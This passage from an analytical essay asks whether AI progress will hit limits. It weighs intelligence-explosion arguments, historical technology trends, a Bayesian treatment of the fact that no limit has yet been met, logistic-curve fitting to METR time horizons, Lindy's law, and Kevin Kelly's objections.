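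His opponents mostly accept that research gets harder, but they reply that AI could increase the amount of research faster than the difficulty rises. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled about 21 times, so an 18-fold rise in researchers means that each doubling took about 14% more of them than the last. If AI systems running on those chips had done all the research, and each doubling in density had doubled the amount they did, research effort would have risen by 100% each time and difficulty by only 14%. Each doubling would then have taken 57% as long as the one before. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this kind of feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns in AI research.

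The American economy as a whole is a less favourable example than Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of its productivity takes over eight times as much research as the last. If research effort only doubled, growth would slow.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper co-written by Tom Davidson in reply to critics such as Thorstad, assumes that doubling effective compute is equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the AI copies would be identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. Davidson's co-author answered that the copies could work on different problems and retrain, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less talented ones. The commenter accepted that a few copies might raise output in proportion, but expected diminishing returns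 after that, and called a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer "a literal groupthink factory". If doubling the number of copies raised useful research by only 10%, the gain wouldn't offset even the 14% rise in difficulty for chips.

The same commenter found a misplaced decimal point in the paper's borrowed estimate of how many times software performance doubles when total research effort doubles. Under the paper's assumptions, any value above 1 would let progress accelerate. The corrected 90% range is 0.82 to 2.42, so progress might or might not accelerate.

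Thorstad's demand for evidence that covers a long stretch of growth therefore still seems reasonable. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast may be an early sign of such a loop, but one increase can't show that more will follow. *Rebooting the singularity* also defends a weaker claim, that AI research by AI could cause a period of rapid progress without explosive growth over many orders of magnitude. Such a period would still matter a great deal for safety, and Thorstad's objections are much weaker against this claim.

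### How far ahead people could have known

An engineer could have estimated when the growth in modem speeds would end. Speeds on dial-up lines rose from 300 bits a second in 1962 to 9,600 with the V.32 standard in 1984, doubling every 4.4 years. At that pace, they would have reached Shannon's limit of 36,000 in about 1992. Modems came within 7% of the limit about four years later. The estimate works because the limit was known exactly and the measure was simple.

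The chip engineers had no such formula for clock speeds, but they could measure how quickly heat was rising and see that the rise couldn't continue. To predict that airliners would stop getting faster, a forecaster in 1960 would have needed more than aerodynamics. They would also have had to predict fuel prices, noise laws and how much passengers would pay to arrive sooner.

People can measure some constraints on AI in advance, including its use of electricity and human text. These may stop one way of making progress while others continue, as heat did with processors. There is no equivalent of Shannon's formula for intelligence, so nobody can calculate a limit for AI the way an engineer in 1984 could have calculated the maximum speed of a modem over a phone line.

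The length of earlier trends is also a poor basis for predicting when AI's growth will end. Clock speeds and dial-up modems each improved for over 30 years, airliner speeds for a few decades, and chip density for more than 50 years. These cases are also a selective sample, since all are famous and this section includes clock speeds, airliners and modems because their growth ended. They still make it likely that growth from any particular AI technique will end, quite possibly because of cost and well before a hard limit. Whether AI as a whole then slows down depends on what researchers have found to replace the technique.

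## How much it proves that no limit has been met

Unlike clock speeds and dial-up modems, AI as a whole has not stopped improving. Some people take this as a sign that it has no limit. Their argument has three premises: machine capability has grown exponentially across a very wide range, a limit would have slowed that growth by now, and the growth has not slowed.

Whether growth has been exponential depends on the unit, since METR's time horizons have grown exponentially while the ECI has risen in roughly a straight line. There is better evidence that growth has not slowed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models.

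The argument's weak premise is that a limit would have slowed growth by now. This is true only if the limit lies in the range AI has already crossed and the tests could detect it. The conclusion that no limit exists is also too broad, because physics limits what a machine of a given size can do in a given time. The argument could show at most that no limit is close enough to matter soon.

### A calculation with Bayes' theorem

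Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Here the evidence is silence, meaning that no limit has appeared so far:

P(limit | silence) = P(silence | limit) × P(limit) / P(silence)

The left side is the probability that a limit exists, given that none has been observed. P(limit) is that probability before anyone looked, and P(silence | limit) is the probability of having observed no limit so far if one does exist.

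Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year for a decade, so AI has crossed roughly ten orders of magnitude. Imagine someone who, before that decade, thought there was a one in two chance of a limit somewhere in the next 40 orders of magnitude, and considered it equally likely to be in any of them. (Forty is a reasonable range to try, because Forethought's estimate leaves room for another 24 to 33 on top of the ten.)

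If the limit exists, the chance that it lies beyond the first ten orders of magnitude is 30/40, or 0.75. If there is no limit in the range, silence is certain. The new probability of a limit is

(0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.375 / 0.875 ≈ 0.43

So ten years of extraordinary growth should lower this person's probability from 0.50 to only 0.43.

The strength of such evidence is its *Bayes factor*, the number of times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. A decade in which no limit is met is 1/0.75, or 1.33, times as probable if there is no limit as if there is one. This is weaker evidence than a single coin toss that lands heads gives for a two-headed coin, since heads is twice as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one.

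The answer changes if the limit could lie only within the first 12 orders of magnitude. The chance of silence would then be just 2/12, and the same calculation gives

(0.167 × 0.5) / (0.167 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.14

The observation is the same in both cases, but the Bayes factor is now 6 because AI has already passed most of the levels where the limit could have been. Unhindered growth rules out limits in the range AI has passed but is almost no evidence about limits beyond it.

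Having met no limit so far even makes a limit just ahead slightly more probable. In the version with 12 orders of magnitude, the chance of a limit in the last two was originally half of 2/12, or about 0.08. After no limit appears in the first ten, it rises to 0.14, because any limit that exists must be in the last two. Someone who started with those beliefs should become much less confident that there is a limit, but more worried about the next two years.

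All these numbers depend on the starting assumptions, which nobody has measured. A person who was 90% sure of a limit within 40 orders of magnitude would still be 87% sure. Starting the count in the 1950s might add 15 orders of magnitude both to the distance crossed and to the whole range, and the probability would fall from 0.50 to 0.35. If the range were 400 orders of magnitude, the probability would hardly change. The calculation therefore shows that anyone who claims the record strongly supports the absence of a limit must already have believed that any limit would come early. It does not estimate the true probability of a limit.

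Computer scientists drew the opposite conclusion from a lack of evidence with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They took 27 years without a faster algorithm as a sign that none existed, though they had searched only among the ideas people had thought of.

### Why a nearby ceiling could go unseen

The calculation assumes that growth continues at full speed until it reaches a limit and stops. If growth instead slows as it approaches the limit, there might be some warning, though very little if it follows a logistic curve.

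Let *x* be the level the original exponential would have reached by now, *y* the actual level and *L* the ceiling. On a logistic curve *y* = *x*(1 − *y*/*L*), which rearranges to

(*x* − *y*)/*x* = *y*/*L*

The curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below.

Suppose that time horizons have a ceiling of 100 hours, an invented figure, and that they double every four months while they are far below it:

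| Months | Exponential | Logistic curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 hours | 5.9 hours | 6% |
| 8 | 25 hours | 20 hours | 20% |
| 16 | 100 hours | 50 hours | 50% |
| 24 | 400 hours | 80 hours | 80% |

Going from a fifth of the ceiling to half of it takes two doublings of the exponential, or eight months, and most of the growth is over eight months after that.

METR's measurements are too imprecise to reveal a slowdown early. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the exponential trend had predicted 60 hours, the estimate would have been 80% too low, but the prediction would still have been inside the interval. The intervals were already wide before models reached the end of the test suite. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5,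 whose estimate was under five hours.

A series of models is more informative than one, because some of the errors average out. But all the models attempt the same tasks, so a fault in the tasks affects every result. The doubling time is also a weak sign of an approaching ceiling. At a fifth of the ceiling, the doubling time would have lengthened only from four months to five, and published estimates of its recent value already range from about three months to nearly five. At half the ceiling it would be eight months, which people should notice after a few more models are released.

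The time horizon is also a flawed measure of slowing because the same proportional increase can reflect different amounts of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human working time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

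If a company's models improved at a steady rate, their time horizons would rise quickly through the easy stretch and then seem to slow down, even if there were no ceiling. A real slowdown could also go unnoticed while models were crossing that stretch. The human times are uncertain because 29% of them are expert estimates rather than usable measurements. The paper doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, only what equal multiples of them mean.

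Some ceilings would give no warning at all until growth was halfway there. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe curves whose growth rate is

*k* × min(1, 2 − 2*y*/*L*)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Below half the ceiling, the smaller number is 1, so growth is exactly exponential. A curve with a ceiling of 100 and one with a ceiling of 1,000 are identical until they reach 50, so even infinitely many perfect measurements below 50 couldn't distinguish them.

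Biologists have the same difficulty with growing populations of cells or animals. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes that nobody can determine the maximum of a logistic curve from early data. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimated the largest population an environment could support, and the range of plausible answers was still extremely wide even when the data covered both the early and middle parts of the curve.

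### Rising inputs, forgotten limits and missing tests

One reason to trust the record of growth less is that performance can rise steadily despite diminishing returns if developers keep putting more resources into each step. Chip density kept doubling, for example, but each doubling took more researchers than the last.

Something similar may explain the recent speed of AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computation.

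Progress could slow sharply even if there is no limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, because its share of a company's training budget can't keep multiplying. Suppose that share rises from 1% to 50% in two years, while the whole budget grows fourfold a year. The computation for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold (50 × 16). If the share stays at 50% over the next two years, the computation grows only 16-fold.

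The gain from a better algorithm can also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might save about 10% on a training run of 10²⁰ operations but make one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Comparing the old and new designs on the larger run would credit the whole improvement to a better algorithm, although most of it depends on having enough compute for a run that large.

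If spending on computation stopped growing, some of this algorithmic progress would therefore stop too. Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question. Until they do, it is hard to know how many of the ten orders of magnitude in the Bayesian example came from ideas that would have worked without the extra hardware.

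People also tend to forget limits once somebody has found a way round them. Transformers that answer immediately can't do long calculations, so developers let them write down their steps. When the gains from pre-training seemed to be levelling off, companies turned to reinforcement learning. A chart of the best system over time shows none of this, because each point comes from whichever method was ahead at the time. AI has never met a limit only if one leaves out the limits that researchers got round.

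Where a chart starts also matters. METR's chart begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so it leaves out the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funding for AI research collapsed after the methods of the time had disappointed.

A short run of successes is weak evidence that researchers will always get round obstacles. If they had an 80% chance of getting round each one, they would still get round five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Five straight successes are therefore only about three times as likely if researchers always succeed as they are if researchers succeed 80% of the time. Ge and colleagues make a similar point about METR's data. They read the exponential trend as a bet that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, which is reasonable after a decade full of them but not guaranteed.

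The benchmarks may also test the wrong tasks. A computer has to mark the answers, and Naam argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people meet at work. Training also works best on clear-cut tasks. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Machines could be close to a limit on that kind of work while every automatically marked score kept rising.

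METR has begun to test judgement directly, and the models it tested did poorly. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the results didn't surprise him, but thought that understanding them would take much more work. Poor results on a new kind of test would be evidence of a limit only if several generations of models showed no improvement.

The Bayesian calculation changes if the tests have only a 50% chance of revealing a limit that AI has already reached. With a range of 40 orders of magnitude, the probability of a limit then falls from 0.50 to 0.47 instead of 0.43. With a range of 12, it falls to 0.37 instead of 0.14. Imperfect tests therefore weaken the evidence most with the narrower range, where the failure to observe a limit had seemed to be strong evidence against one.

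The same caution applies to METR's finding that nothing at Anthropic seemed likely to stop progress over the following 12 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said it was not confident in this conclusion. It also warned that the index behind its estimate of acceleration covers tasks that are easy to check and may therefore overstate the real improvement.

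### "Every exponential ends"

Every exponential ends, as the physics of computation shows, so AI's exponential growth will end too. But this doesn't support the claim that AI will level off soon, although people who expect that often argue from it.

Alberto, in *Something Has Gone Terribly Wrong at Anthropic*, a post on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, illustrates the premise with a chessboard. One grain of sand goes on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The last square needs about nine billion billion grains, which he says would use up all the sand on the world's beaches. Anyone can work out when the sand will run out because the amount of sand is roughly known and the board has 64 squares, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI.

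Alberto himself recalls Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's remark that no exponential is forever, but "forever" can be delayed, as it was for chips.

*The AI Bottle* compares AI to Bartlett's bacteria, which double every minute until they fill their bottle at noon, and asks what it would mean if AI were now at 11:55. But the bacteria also double every minute at 11:05, so their growth rate doesn't show how close the bottle is to full. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* argues that self-improving AI would level off after "some number of iterations", because any exponential in a finite space must. A commenter replied that this was a fairly convincing case that limits exist, but not an argument about how fast or how far AI could improve.

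One could try to estimate when growth will end by fitting an S-curve to the data. In a LessWrong debate, *All exponentials are eventually S curves*, one participant prefers S-curves because an exponential forecast is sure to fail at some unspecified point, while an S-curve makes a definite claim about how growth will end, so people can learn from it if it is wrong. This is a fair point about how to make forecasts, but fitting an S-curve requires a ceiling, and early data doesn't contain one.

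A fitted ceiling tends to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that larger errors in the data make this worse. It advises forecasters to favour the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found a similar bias in a simulated epidemic. Until the real turning point arrived, each logistic curve they fitted to the cases so far put the turning point close to the date of the forecast.

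They also give real examples. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, with plenty of data and a sound reason to expect one, but production kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted that Covid-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

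Astral Codex Ten adds that forecasters predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, and that the United Nations kept projecting a slowdown in the fall of birth rates in countries where they were falling. Both trends must level off eventually, but a forecaster's feeling that a trend has gone on long enough is a poor guide to when it will.

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for AI models and found that its midpoint, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, had already passed on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later, and METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, according to Zero Shot Press. The implied ceiling was therefore about four and a half hours at most. Estimates for two later models exceed that. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon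 of 12 hours, and METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

Ge and colleagues had said they were trying only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their curve fit the existing data more closely than METR's exponential did, but it still failed, which shows that a close fit to past data can be useless for predicting a ceiling. That failure doesn't rule out a higher ceiling, or their more general idea that progress depends on a succession of technologies.

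An Astral Codex Ten essay proposes that people who don't understand what drives a trend default instead to *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, when many people think the era of scaling began, AI had been improving quickly for seven years, so one would expect about seven more. The essay puts the chance that the trend lasts less than two more years at 22%.

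The 22% comes from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's duration. If fewer than two years remain after the first seven, more than 7/9 of that duration has already passed. A random moment has a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of falling in the last 2/9. By the same reasoning, there is an even chance that the trend will last at least another seven years. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval for the time remaining that runs from about four months to 133 years.

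The choice of starting date also changes the answer. Counting from the acceleration that Epoch found after April 2024, the growth had lasted only two years when the essay appeared, and the chance that it would last less than two more rises to 50%. The present may also not be a random moment, since people are most likely to ask how long a trend will last when it has become dramatic. Lindy's law is useful mainly for showing that not knowing when a trend will end is no reason to expect any particular date, including an early one.

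A better forecast has to name what will stop the growth and estimate when. Energy is the best candidate so far, because if computation keeps growing at close to its present rate, it would put serious pressure on the electricity supply within years. Even people who know the details disagree about the timing or decline to commit to an estimate. Genewein and colleagues think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000, or might equally reach the natural limits of current methods by then.

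### Kelly's objection

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) complains that people who expect superhuman AI assume intelligence can grow without limit, and he finds no evidence for this. He writes that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason is probably finite as well. He asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

Kelly is right that nobody has shown intelligence to be unlimited, and no record of growth, however long, could show it. But his comparisons are weaker than they seem. Cosmologists don't know whether space is finite. Speed does have a maximum, but light travels more than two million times as fast as a diving peregrine falcon, the fastest animal, so a quantity can have a limit that living things are nowhere near.

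Kelly also objected that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially. When he asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential growth in intelligence itself, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels rise linearly. Kelly's objection was fair in 2017, but the time horizons METR measures have since grown exponentially, at least on certain tasks.

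The best reply to Kelly is that AI can surpass people even if intelligence has a limit, as long as that limit is above the human level. Given the biological constraints on human brains, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already produced the best possible mind. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), supports Kelly's view that no sudden explosion is imminent but still describes it as almost certain that machines will eventually overtake people.

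Kelly answers that trade-offs prevent engineers from making one machine the best at everything, so a general mind will always lose to specialised ones. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay written partly against Kelly, replies that this confuses the constraints on evolved brains with constraints on intelligence in general. An animal that spends more energy on memory has less for everything else, but a company can buy more memory for a machine without weakening its other abilities. Machines still face trade-offs because money and electricity are limited, but a machine's budget can be far larger than a brain's.

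The Bayesian calculation also counts against a ceiling at human level. The fact that no limit has been met is strong evidence against one that machines should already have hit, such as a ceiling at human level in chess, though it is poor evidence against a limit 30 orders of magnitude away.

Kelly could accept all of this. He thinks of intelligence as many separate abilities, each with its own limit, and he grants that calculators are better than people at arithmetic. On that view, his question needs a separate answer for each ability. In arithmetic, chess and Go, the limit is clearly above human level. In judging philosophical arguments or designing a useful experiment, machines still seem to do worse than skilled people, so we can't yet rule out a ceiling at human level there. But chess programs also played worse than the best people for about 40 years before overtaking them.
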